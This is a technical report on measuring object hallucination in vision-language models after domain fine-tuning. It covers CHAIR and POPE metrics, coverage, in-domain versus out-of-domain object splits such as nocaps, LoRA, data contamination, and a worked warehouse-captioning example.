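# Object hallucination in vision-language models after domain fine-tuning: measuring it on in-domain and out-of-domain objects

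## What object hallucination is and how fine-tuning could change it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with some text, and produces text. Object hallucination occurs when the model names an object that is not in the image, or says that such an object is present when asked about it. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied this error in systems that wrote one-sentence captions, and researchers have continued to study it in every later generation of VLMs. Developers often adapt a finished VLM through domain fine-tuning, which is further training on one narrow kind of image, caption or question. This changes which objects the model names and what it calls them, and it could make hallucination rarer or more common. The hallucination rate alone does not show whether the model has become better at describing images.

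### One photograph, three models

A hypothetical photograph shows a breakfast table with a loaf of bread, a jar of jam and a samovar, the metal urn in which Russians heat water for tea. There are no cups. Model A outputs, "Bread, jam and a samovar on a table, with two teacups." Model B outputs, "Bread on a table, next to a container." Model C outputs, "I can't tell what is in this picture."

Only Model A hallucinates. It invents one object, while B and C invent none, so it ranks last on a count of invented objects. But A is also the only model whose output identifies the samovar on the table. B and C fail in other ways, which need separate terms.

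B omitted the jam. Omitting an object from a caption is not always a fault because, as Rohrbach and colleagues point out, captions are summaries and nobody expects them to list everything. They also cite research with visually impaired users, some of whom prefer captions that cover more of the scene, while others prefer captions that are correct. Object coverage is the share of the objects in an image that a caption names. A names all three objects, and B names one, or two if "container" counts for the samovar. In answer to a yes-or-no question, an omission is a wrong "no". *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person is holding a spoon and the model answers that there is no spoon.

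Papers differ on whether omissions count as hallucination. Si and colleagues call the denied spoon an "omission hallucination" and the invented object a "fabrication hallucination". *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) also counts the omission of essential features as hallucination. The narrower definition, which counts only invented objects, is better for measurement. A model can invent fewer objects but omit more by writing shorter captions, and a score that adds the two errors together would hide this change.

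B also called the samovar a container. This is misnaming, which comes in degrees. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) separates an exact name from a close parent category ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), a much broader category ("dog" for a samoyed) and a wrong answer. "Container" is a much broader category, true but of little use, and a vague name like this is a misnaming but not a hallucination. A false name such as "lamp" would be both, because there is no lamp on the table, even though B would be responding to a real object.

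Model C abstained, meaning it declined to answer. Whether that is an error depends on the picture and the model. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on conflicting video, sound and text, distinguishes wrong abstention, where a model declines although the evidence supports an answer, from missed abstention, where a model answers confidently although the evidence supports no answer. If the photograph is clear, C's reply is a wrong abstention. Over-refusal is slightly narrower, meaning abstention on a question the model could have answered correctly, so a model that has never learned what a samovar is does not over-refuse when it declines to name one.

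Several related errors are outside this report's scope. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, separate object hallucination from false attributes (a wooden samovar) and false relations (a samovar standing on the bread). *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) also separates text that contradicts the image from text that contradicts established facts, such as a claim that samovars come from Peru.

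### How a VLM arrives at a word

Most VLMs have three parts, which Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, write down as a chain of functions. An image encoder turns the image $I$ into a set of vectors, $v = f(I)$, each of which describes a patch of the picture. A connecting layer, which papers also call a projector, adapter or merger, converts these vectors to the size of the language model's own word vectors, $x = g(v)$. The language model then reads the converted vectors alongside the words of the question $q$, as if they were more words, and computes a probability for every possible next token $y_t$ (a token is a word or a piece of one):

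$$p_\theta(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens the model has already written and $\theta$ for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it produces an end marker.

In real systems, the connecting layer can be several modules. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open general-purpose VLMs in which a small two-layer network compresses each two-by-two block of image features into a single visual token. Additional connecting modules feed features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

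A vision-language model (VLM) predicts each word from the image, the question and the words so far. Its language model learned to continue text from text alone, before an image encoder was attached, and it can still compute next-word probabilities without an image. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the image contributes by computing these probabilities with and without it. If they are nearly the same, the image contributed little to the word. In the paper's example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, outputs "seven" as the number of dwarfs whether or not it receives the picture.

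An older case shows the same thing. A captioning system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image of a plate without a fork. Rohrbach and colleagues compared this caption with the top guesses of two other models. A classifier that had only the image guessed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a text model that had only the preceding words guessed fork, spoon and bowl, so the fork came from the caption's wording. Model A's teacups could have the same origin, since "teacups" is a likely continuation after "samovar". Once a model has named an invented object, its name also influences the words that follow. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason to expect more invented objects towards the end of a long description.

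The wording of a question can also lead a model to hallucinate an object. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) includes questions about the colour or another attribute of an object that is plausible in the scene but absent from it. A model that answers "white" when asked the colour of teacups that aren't in the image has accepted the false premise that they are there.

Hallucinations can also start with the images. Si and colleagues argue that if toilets and sinks appear together in many training images, the model may learn to treat part of a toilet as evidence of a sink. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) attributes most of the hallucinated objects in its own test to misread image regions that resemble those objects, whereas Ren and colleagues attribute hallucination mainly to the language model. If the main source is patterns learned from text, fine-tuning on new text should change hallucination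 considerably, even when the encoder stays the same. If the main source is misread image regions, training the language model on better captions will leave much of the problem in place. Both probably occur, in proportions that differ between models and between tests.

A caption is therefore an incomplete record of what a model recognises. Han and colleagues describe a model that included a non-existent potted plant in a long caption, then answered "no" when they asked whether the image contained one.

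### Pre-training, instruction tuning and domain fine-tuning

VLMs are trained in stages. *V-GIFT* (2026) describes the simplest common recipe, which starts with an encoder and a language model, each already pre-trained on large general datasets. Developers first train the connecting layer on image-caption pairs while the encoder stays frozen. They then do visual instruction tuning, which trains on questions, requests and tasks about images, each paired with a reference answer. Larger projects add much more training between these steps. For Qwen3-VL, developers first trained only the connecting layer, using about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition data. They then trained the whole model on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed data, followed by training on longer inputs and several rounds of post-training.

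A general instruction-tuned model is a VLM trained in this way on many kinds of instruction, with no later specialisation. Domain fine-tuning continues training from that point, or from an earlier one, on a single kind of material. The captioning models in Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, are a clear early example. Their developers pre-trained them on millions of image-text pairs, then fine-tuned them on the COCO training set, which has about 82,000 everyday photographs with at least five captions each. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune current VLMs on material that includes bird species, medical questions and reading the time from clocks. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. In recent work it is often a general instruction-tuned model, but the 2022 captioners did not go through general instruction tuning. Comparing one of them with a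 general model therefore mixes the effect of the narrow data with the effects of differences in earlier training.

Captioning datasets and instruction data differ in style as well as subject. A captioning dataset teaches a model one length, one format, and perhaps a few hundred recurring object names, and its annotators normally don't write that a picture is unclear. Instruction data includes short and long answers, corrections, and sometimes refusals. A fine-tuned model can therefore score differently from a general one because it writes twelve words where the other writes two hundred, regardless of what it has learned about objects.

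### The loss that fine-tuning minimises

Fine-tuning usually minimises the same quantity as the earlier stages, the cross-entropy of the next token. For $N$ training examples, each with an image, a question or prompt $q_i$ and a target text $y_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, q_i, y_{i,<t})$$

The training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the target text. A probability near one adds almost nothing to the sum, and a probability near zero adds a lot. The sum usually covers only the answer. *GroundAnything* (2026), for example, excludes the prompt and the visual tokens when it trains on images.

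This formula has no term for the objects in the picture. If the target caption mentions teacups, predicting "teacups" lowers the loss by the same amount whether the prediction came from the image or from the word "samovar". If annotators described things they inferred but could not see, the model learns to do the same. Captions that mention only visible objects have the opposite effect. During training, the preceding words $y_{i,<t}$ always come from the target text, so the model gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

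The formula also shows how fine-tuning can make a model stop using an object's name. Suppose the base model has reached "Bread on a table, next to a" and gives "samovar" a probability of 0.40 and "container" 0.20 (invented figures, with each word as one token). The fine-tuning captions call every such vessel a container. The loss on that token is $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$, and training that raises the probability of "container" to 0.80 reduces the loss to 0.22. Because the probabilities must sum to one, "samovar" can now have at most 0.20, and the model will usually write "container". The encoder may still represent samovars exactly as before.

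In name suppression, the model no longer produces an object's name after fine-tuning but can still recognise the object, for instance by answering "yes" when asked whether there is a samovar. Forgetting is more serious because the model can no longer recognise the object, however the question is asked. Zhu and colleagues propose that much apparent forgetting in VLMs is a shift in output probabilities caused by the new task's answer format. To test for this shift, they train a model on counting and check whether number words have become more likely in ordinary captions.

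### Which weights the training changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. It takes the model from its pre-trained weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as the model has weights, so each specialised version must be stored as a complete new copy. Reports use the term "full fine-tuning" loosely for VLMs. *V-GIFT* notes that some developers train all three parts of the model at the instruction stage, while others, as with LLaVA, train only the connecting layer and the language model.

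At the other extreme, fine-tuning changes only the connecting layer. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) trains about 50 million weights between a vision encoder and a language model with 743 billion weights. The language model keeps its vocabulary and the patterns it learned from text, but it may use them differently because the connecting layer's output is part of its input. In that study, training the connecting layer on answers with an empty reasoning section suppressed the language model's reasoning, even though the language model's own weights had not changed. Training the connecting layer could in principle suppress an object name in the same way.

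Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between the two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. Training updates only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins as an exact copy of the base model. A factor of $\alpha/r$ scales the addition. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million, or 0.8%. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ to run the model at its original speed, or subtract it again to recover the base model for comparison.

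Training a small number of weights can still have a large effect on how a model names objects, depending largely on where those weights are. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention weights, which govern how the model combines information from different positions in its input. *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (2026) applies it at rank 16 to the attention weights, the word vectors and the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into word probabilities, so that the model can change its output language. "Fine-tuned with LoRA" describes both set-ups, so an evaluator who wants to explain a change in object names has to know where the trainable weights were added.

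### What an evaluator has to find out

The first question is whether fine-tuning increases object hallucination, reduces it, or leaves it unchanged. This needs separate answers for in-domain objects, which appear in the fine-tuning text, and out-of-domain objects, which do not. Researchers usually measure hallucination with CHAIR, which counts the objects in a caption that are missing from the image's list of true objects, and POPE, which tests models with yes-or-no questions about present and absent objects.

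Fine-tuning may also suppress unfamiliar names. If a fine-tuned model's caption omits a samovar or calls it a container, the caption alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to recognize the object or only the ability to name it. To find out, the evaluator has to ask both the base model and the fine-tuned model about the same object in more than one way.

Lastly, a model may have a low hallucination rate only because it rarely answers or names few objects. Model C would never invent an object, but its answer rate, the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining, would be zero, and so would its coverage of objects.

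## Sorting test objects into in-domain and out-of-domain

Whether an object is in-domain depends on the data used to fine-tune the model. A dolphin is in-domain for a model fine-tuned on marine surveys, but not for one fine-tuned on captions of kitchens and streets. Public test sets come with their objects already sorted, but usually relative to COCO, so anyone who fine-tunes on other data has to sort them again.

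### Building the lists

The first step is to collect every object name in the fine-tuning text, and a part-of-speech tagger can do most of this. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, used one to extract the nouns, adjectives and verbs from captions. Single nouns are too crude for sorting objects, because a hand truck is not a truck. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) extracts whole noun phrases instead. The search should cover the training questions as well as the answers, because ten thousand questions about forklifts pair the word with pictures of forklifts even if the loss excludes the questions.

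The next step is to group synonyms. Dai and colleagues put every word into the singular and use a list that maps "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" to "dog". Without the list, "dog" in a caption would count as a hallucination if the reference mentioned only a puppy. Such lists need handwritten exceptions, because a phrase like "baby elephant" would otherwise match the class "person" through the word "baby". This becomes laborious with hundreds of classes, so *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* converts each phrase and class name into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and matches each phrase to the most similar class if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Related objects can have similar embeddings, so somebody should still check the matches.

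The evaluator should keep each object's exact name alongside the merged name. If "samovar" is replaced by "container" at this stage, no later test can detect that the model has stopped writing "samovar".

The photographs used to test objects need complete labels, because a question about an absent object has a known answer only if annotators looked for that object and did not find it. According to *RePOPE* (2025), a paper on labelling errors in POPE, COCO's annotators checked every image for all 80 COCO classes, so POPE treats an unlabelled object as absent. Many larger datasets lack such complete labels. The object-grounding researchers rejected three of them, including Open Images, because the annotators had not labelled every object in every image.

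Sorting is then a matter of counting. Let $n(o)$ be the number of fine-tuning examples whose text names object $o$ under any of its synonyms, and let $\tau$ be a threshold that the evaluator fixes in advance:

$$o \text{ is } \begin{cases} \text{in-domain} & \text{if } n(o) \ge \tau \\ \text{rare} & \text{if } 0 < n(o) < \tau \\ \text{out-of-domain} & \text{if } n(o) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The rare objects are best reported separately or left out. They are technically in-domain because the text includes them, but a model learns very little about an object from three mentions in 20,000 captions.

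Another check is to look for objects that appear in many of the fine-tuning photographs but are not mentioned in any caption. These objects are out-of-domain by the count above, but the training has repeatedly rewarded the model for leaving them out. They are worth marking on the list because they are the most likely candidates for name suppression.

### Balancing the groups

In-domain and out-of-domain objects will rarely be equally hard. Captions tend to name large, central things, so the out-of-domain objects are often small or half hidden, and a model may miss them just because of that. The simplest remedy is to try to pair each out-of-domain object with an in-domain one that fills a similar share of the picture, is about as common in everyday photographs and text, and is about as easy for the base model to recognise.

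Frequency matters for absent objects too. POPE showed that models tend to hallucinate objects that are frequent in their training data or that often appear alongside the objects in the picture, as *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) notes. If the absent in-domain objects are mostly common household things and the absent out-of-domain ones are rare, the in-domain hallucination rate will probably be higher whatever the fine-tuning did. The two groups should therefore have similar frequencies in general data, but not in the fine-tuning text, because frequency there is what separates them.

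The base model's accuracy is a convenient measure of visual difficulty, provided it is measured on different photographs from those in the final test. If the evaluator uses the test photographs to keep only the out-of-domain objects on which the base model did well, some of those scores will be high by chance. Those chance gains won't carry over to the fine-tuned model, so it will appear to have got worse even if its underlying accuracy is unchanged.

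### nocaps, the usual public split

Most captioning papers use the split introduced in *nocaps* ("novel object captioning at scale"; Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018). The benchmark contains 15,100 photographs from Open Images, an object-detection dataset with 600 classes, and 166,100 captions collected for them, eleven per photograph. Ten captions serve as references, and the eleventh is scored on the same measures as a human baseline. The benchmark tests captioning models trained on COCO captions. Under its main rules, models may also learn about other objects from Open Images labels, but not from additional human-written image captions.

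Agrawal and colleagues matched COCO's 80 labelled classes to Open Images classes by hand. They then added 39 classes, such as plate and tree, that COCO does not label but that its training captions mention more than 1,000 times each. These 119 classes are in-domain. Another 394 are out-of-domain, and 87 do not appear in the benchmark, mostly because they are parts of other objects, very broad categories or too rare. The count has to use the text because sorting by COCO's label list alone would have put trees among the unfamiliar objects.

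The classes determine three groups of photographs:

| Group | Rule | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Contains only in-domain classes | 1,311 |
| Near-domain | Contains both kinds | 7,406 |
| Out-of-domain | Contains no in-domain classes | 1,883 |

These groups contain photographs, but measuring hallucination by domain requires grouping objects. In one near-domain photograph, a man in a red hat holds a shotgun in the air. A captioner that Agrawal and colleagues trained only on COCO captions described "a man in a red shirt holding a baseball bat". It missed the shotgun, which is out-of-domain, and invented a baseball bat, which is in-domain. The evaluator should sort by the invented object when measuring hallucination and by the missed object when measuring coverage. A single score for the near-domain group, which makes up 70% of the test photographs, mixes errors on in-domain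 and out-of-domain objects.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that many of the 394 out-of-domain classes do occur in COCO captions, but only rarely. They conclude from their experiments that even rare mentions can be enough for a model to learn how to use a name in a sentence, though not to connect it with what the object looks like. This could plausibly encourage hallucination, which is another reason to keep rare objects separate.

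Human captions help check whether the out-of-domain photographs are harder to describe. On CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches the references, people scored 80.6 on the in-domain photographs and 91.6 on the out-of-domain ones, while the COCO-only captioner fell from 74.3 to 30.1. The out-of-domain photographs were evidently not harder for people, but these people were given a list of the objects in each picture. Agrawal and colleagues added the lists because a worker in a pilot study had called a red panda a "brown rodent".

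Later papers define the groups differently, sometimes without saying so. *Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning* (2021) describes the out-of-domain objects as never seen in COCO, which is stricter than the original rule. *ALOHa* (2024), which uses nocaps to build a test for hallucination detectors, describes near-domain objects as "related to" those of COCO, although the original group consists of photographs that contain both in-domain and out-of-domain objects. The split is still used, for instance in *RORPCap* (2025), which trains on COCO and reports scores for all three groups.

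Dai and colleagues use COCO's test set as the in-domain test and photographs from the nocaps validation set as the out-of-domain test, and they merge the 600 Open Images classes into 139 coarser ones. The two tests therefore differ in their photograph sources and object lists, as well as in how familiar the objects are. Coarser classes also blur the boundary between the groups. For example, COCO captions often mention cats but rarely tigers, so a class containing both would fit neither group.

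### What else "out-of-domain" can mean

Even a correct count of names leaves several kinds of novelty that papers put under the same label.

| What is new | What is familiar | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The name, in the fine-tuning text | The object, from pre-training | A dolphin, for a general VLM fine-tuned on COCO captions |
| The object, in all training | At most its general kind | A machine that went on sale after the model's training ended |
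| The kind of image | The object and its name | A dog in a badly blurred photograph |
| The combination | Each object separately | A toaster in a bathroom |
| The question format | The object, its name and the image | "Is there a dog in the image?", for a model trained only to write captions |

This report counts objects in the first two rows as out-of-domain. An evaluator can usually confirm the first row by searching the fine-tuning text, but can seldom confirm the second because many developers do not publish their full training data. Song and colleagues found this when they tried to trace what VLMs had learned from. A current VLM's pre-training data almost certainly included dolphins, so its failure to name one after fine-tuning on COCO means something different from the same failure in a 2018 captioner that had only COCO captions to learn from.

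The factor in the third row can raise hallucination even when the objects stay the same. *ClipTTT* (Nath, Das and colleagues, 2026) degraded images in fifteen ways, including noise, fog and blur, and found that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated more objects as the degradation became more severe. At the highest severity, the share of named objects that were not in the picture ranged from 13.5% under fog to 21.2% under zoom blur.

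Changing how questions are phrased can lower a model's score. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter VLM, on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images. It then scored 86.3% on VQAv2's validation questions and 78.9% on a rephrased set. The base model also did about four points worse on the rephrased set, so roughly half of the seven-point drop may have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. A format can also be so unfamiliar that the test fails. The models in the object-grounding study did not follow POPE's instructions at all until the researchers added yes-or-no questions to the training data.

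Huang and colleagues also use "near" differently from nocaps, where it describes a mixture of classes. Their near test sets look similar to the training data but differ in meaning, and their far test sets differ in both appearance and meaning. Results for "near" data in the two literatures are therefore not comparable.

Image novelty and object novelty usually arrive together, but an evaluator can measure the first separately. Huang and colleagues compute an embedding $z$ for each test image or question and measure its Mahalanobis distance from the training data:

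$$S(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training embeddings and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The same difference from $\mu$ adds more to the distance in directions where the training embeddings vary little. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between how close a test set's images are to the training data and accuracy on that set, though this is based on only a few test sets. If the photographs of out-of-domain objects are much further from the training data than those of in-domain objects, the evaluator should replace some of them before attributing worse results to the objects themselves.

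### COCO in both training and testing

CHAIR and POPE originally used COCO's photographs and its closed list of 80 object classes. Many developers also train on COCO's captions, or on the question sets, region descriptions and LLaVA instruction data that other researchers built from its images. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* criticizes this overlap between training and test data. A model trained on this data should hallucinate less on COCO than elsewhere, so COCO scores probably underestimate hallucination in ordinary use.

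Removing duplicate images can still leave the same kinds of objects in the training and test sets. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) describes a method tuned on instructions about COCO images and tested on 5,000 other COCO images. The two sets contain different photographs but share a vocabulary and typical combinations of objects. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses the COCO version of POPE and adds photographs from Pascal VOC, an older dataset. Because Pascal VOC has 20 common classes, adding it changes the photographs more than the vocabulary.

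The object-grounding study found that grounding, which teaches a model to tie words to regions of the image, had little or no consistent effect on hallucination, despite a popular claim that it reduces it. The researchers built VLMs on three language models, Llama-3, Phi-3 and Vicuna. They trained a basic version of each on COCO captions and related data, and other versions with one or two grounding tasks added. They tested all of them on COCO and on Objects365, whose 365 classes include COCO's 80. In Objects365 captions, the share of named objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.5% to 12.5% for Llama-3 with both grounding tasks, but rose from 12.4% to 12.6% for Vicuna. The researchers caution that they used less training data than many other projects, so an effect could still appear at a larger scale.

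Their basic models are more informative for sorting objects. The researchers made two new POPE tests from Objects365, one with COCO's 80 classes and one with the other 285. On the adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often accompany those in the picture, accuracy was as follows:

| Language model | COCO photographs, 80 classes | Objects365 photographs, same 80 classes | Objects365 photographs, other 285 classes |
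|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 75.8% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3 | 81.9% | 73.7% | 66.4% |
| Vicuna | 81.4% | 70.8% | 64.1% |

Scores fell eight to eleven points when the photographs changed and about seven more when the classes changed. More than half of the drop therefore appeared with familiar objects, though comparing only the first and last columns would have made all of it look like an effect of unfamiliar ones. The seven points are only approximate, because COCO's captions name many things outside its 80 classes, probably including some of the 285.

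The drop between the first two columns fits the contamination argument but does not prove it, since Objects365 photographs could be harder. The study has no models trained without COCO, but Song and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5, one with COCO's training captions and one without. They removed a word from each COCO validation caption and asked the model to fill the gap, given the image. The version trained on COCO restored about 38% of the words, compared with 32.5% for the other. Its advantage shrank to three points on captions paraphrased by translating them into Chinese and back, so some of the benefit came from COCO's exact wording. The experiment shows that COCO training raises scores on COCO photographs the model was not trained on, although it tested filling gaps rather than avoiding invented objects.

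nocaps offers no sure escape. Song and colleagues found that Phi-3-Vision's training data included a collection built partly from Open Images, which is also the source of nocaps. They applied the same paraphrase test to twelve existing models and concluded that contamination was widespread. This part of their evidence is weaker. Phi-3-Vision lost 3.6 points to paraphrasing on nocaps and 5.7 on a recent set of artwork captions that Song and colleagues had chosen as a less exposed comparison. The test may partly measure how badly a model copes with odd wording.

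The timing of the contamination affects a before-and-after comparison. If the base model had COCO in its pre-training, the fine-tuned model inherited the same advantage, and much of it cancels out in the comparison. If COCO entered only with the fine-tuning, only the fine-tuned model has the advantage, which can look like a general reduction in hallucination. Testing on photographs taken after both models finished training avoids the problem.

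### An invented example: the warehouse model

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general instruction-tuned VLM on 20,000 photographs from a company's warehouses, each with a one-sentence caption. After merging synonyms, the evaluator finds 60 object names that each appear in at least 100 captions, including forklift, pallet, hand truck and conveyor belt, and classifies these objects as in-domain.

The evaluator adds 40 objects that no caption names, such as a bicycle, a guitar, an umbrella and a samovar. The base model recognises all of them. Ten of the 40, including a fire extinguisher, are visible in the training photographs, and the other 30 are not.

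If the evaluator photographed the 60 objects in a warehouse and the 40 in homes, a difference between the groups could come from the objects or the setting. So the evaluator takes new photographs of all 100 objects in two settings: a warehouse that supplied no training data, and homes and the streets outside them, with the streets used for objects too large to fit indoors, such as a forklift. Annotators check every photograph for all 100 objects. If the fine-tuned model does worse than the base model on the guitar in both settings but not on the hand truck, the missing name is the likelier cause. If it does worse on both objects in homes and on neither in the warehouse, the unfamiliar setting is the likelier cause.

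## Scoring hallucination in captions and in answers

CHAIR scores hallucination in captions, where an evaluator can check only the objects the model names. POPE scores answers to yes-or-no questions about particular objects, which the evaluator has to choose. Both metrics need some adjustment before they can be used to compare hallucination on in-domain and out-of-domain objects.

### CHAIR and coverage

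Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in their 2018 study. The procedure merges the synonyms in a caption, matches them to a fixed list of objects and compares the result with the objects known to be in the image. A special rule stops a hot dog from counting as a dog. CHAIR has an instance score and a sentence score:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects named}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

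Neither score changes when a model leaves something out, so a third number has to cover omissions:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{true objects named}}{\text{all true objects}}$$

Coverage is the same thing as recall, and *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) uses both words for it.

Suppose the warehouse model captions four photographs, and the evaluator has a complete list of the relevant objects in each. Boxes, shelves, forklifts, pallets, hand trucks and conveyor belts are in-domain.

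| Photo | True objects | Caption | Named | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forklift, pallet, fire extinguisher | "A forklift lifting a pallet." | 2 | none |
| 2 | hand truck, box, guitar | "A hand truck loaded with boxes and a pallet." | 3 | pallet |
| 3 | conveyor belt, box, umbrella | "Boxes on a conveyor belt." | 2 | none |
| 4 | pallet, shelf, bicycle | "A forklift and a hand truck beside a pallet." | 3 | forklift, hand truck |

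Three of the ten objects named in the captions are invented, so CHAIR$_i$ is 30%. Two of the four captions contain an invented object, so CHAIR$_s$ is 50%. Coverage is 7 out of 12, or 58%. These figures come from counts pooled across all captions. Averaging the four captions' separate CHAIR$_i$ scores would give 25% instead of 30%, so a report should include the method used.

Splitting the same counts by domain is more informative. All three invented objects are in-domain. The model named seven of the eight true in-domain objects and none of the four out-of-domain ones. Its out-of-domain CHAIR$_i$ is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A script that prints 0% in this case would make the model look perfect on out-of-domain objects, even though it never named one.

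The captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues tested are now outdated, but the results still matter for evaluation. On the main COCO test, the share of captions containing an invented object (CHAIR$_s$) ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% across captioners. Better scores on the usual captioning measures did not guarantee a lower share, so an evaluator can't use a measure such as CIDEr as a substitute for a hallucination score. When the developers of one captioner, TopDown, trained it to maximise CIDEr, it gained almost ten points on that measure, but its CHAIR$_s$ rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

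When the training captions left out certain objects that appeared in the test, TopDown's CHAIR$_s$ rose from 8.4% to 12.1% and its CHAIR$_i$ from 6.0% to 9.1%. This is early evidence that unfamiliar objects lead to more hallucination. But the scores combine all objects, so they don't show whether the model invented familiar objects in place of the ones it hadn't learned.

### Short captions score better

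A model that names fewer objects has fewer chances to hallucinate one. If each named object independently had a 5% chance of being hallucinated, a caption with $n$ objects would contain at least one hallucination with probability $1 - 0.95^n$. That probability is about 10% for two objects and 40% for ten, although the error rate per object is the same.

CHAIR$_i$ would stay at 5% under this assumption. In practice it often rises as well, probably because models name the obvious objects first and then move on to less certain ones. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) tested several VLMs with two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". The table shows the scores for each prompt, in that order.

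| Model | Average length | CHAIR$_i$ | CHAIR$_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64 → 91 | 10.5% → 18.8% | 32.7% → 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 12 → 46 | 11.1% → 18.2% | 15.0% → 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25 → 116 | 6.7% → 9.2% | 9.5% → 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 9 → 8 | 2.6% → 2.5% | 3.7% → 3.4% |

LLaVA has a lower CHAIR$_i$ than MultiModal-GPT with one prompt and a higher one with the other. Caption length doesn't fully explain this, because MiniGPT-4 wrote almost five times as much under the second prompt and its CHAIR$_i$ rose by only 2.5 points. These models are all from 2023, but the arithmetic behind the sentence score applies to any model.

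Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between average caption length and hallucination. However, their systems wrote about nine words per caption, so there was little variation in length with which to detect a link. Even in these short captions, hallucinated objects tended to come late, on average as the sixth word.

InstructBLIP has low hallucination scores, but its captions also leave out more of the objects in the image. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, counted 2.2 objects per caption for InstructBLIP and 5.0 for LLaVA. Only 4% of InstructBLIP's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 51% of LLaVA's, but InstructBLIP covered 62% of the objects that were there, compared with 85% for LLaVA.

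The warehouse model, which learned from one-sentence captions, would have the same advantage over a wordier base model. A fixed protocol helps a little. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) gives every model the same instruction to describe the image in detail, limits captions to 512 tokens and reports average length and coverage alongside both CHAIR scores. It also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision ($1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$) and coverage. For the four warehouse captions, precision is 70% and F1 is 64%. Because F1 combines invented and omitted objects in one score, precision and coverage should also be reported separately.

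A fine-tuned model may write only one sentence no matter how the evaluator prompts it for detail. The evaluator can then prompt the base model for one sentence too, or score only the first three objects each model names. Both comparisons are imperfect. Still, if the fine-tuned model hallucinates less than the base model in full captions but not among the first three objects, its shorter captions probably explain the difference.

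### Objects missing from CHAIR's list or from the references

With its original list of COCO's 80 classes, CHAIR would ignore every forklift, pallet, box and conveyor belt in the warehouse captions. Unless someone added an exception like the one for hot dogs, it would match only the "truck" in "hand truck". It would then count both hand trucks as invented trucks, including the real one in photo 2, so CHAIR$_i$ would be 100%.

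Detailed captions of ordinary photographs cause the same problem. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) compared CHAIR's word matching with hand-marked objects in human-written captions. Word matching found 28% of the objects in one dataset and 2% in DOCCI, a set of long, detailed descriptions. A language model found 97% in both. An invented object that CHAIR doesn't recognise as an object can't raise the hallucination rate.

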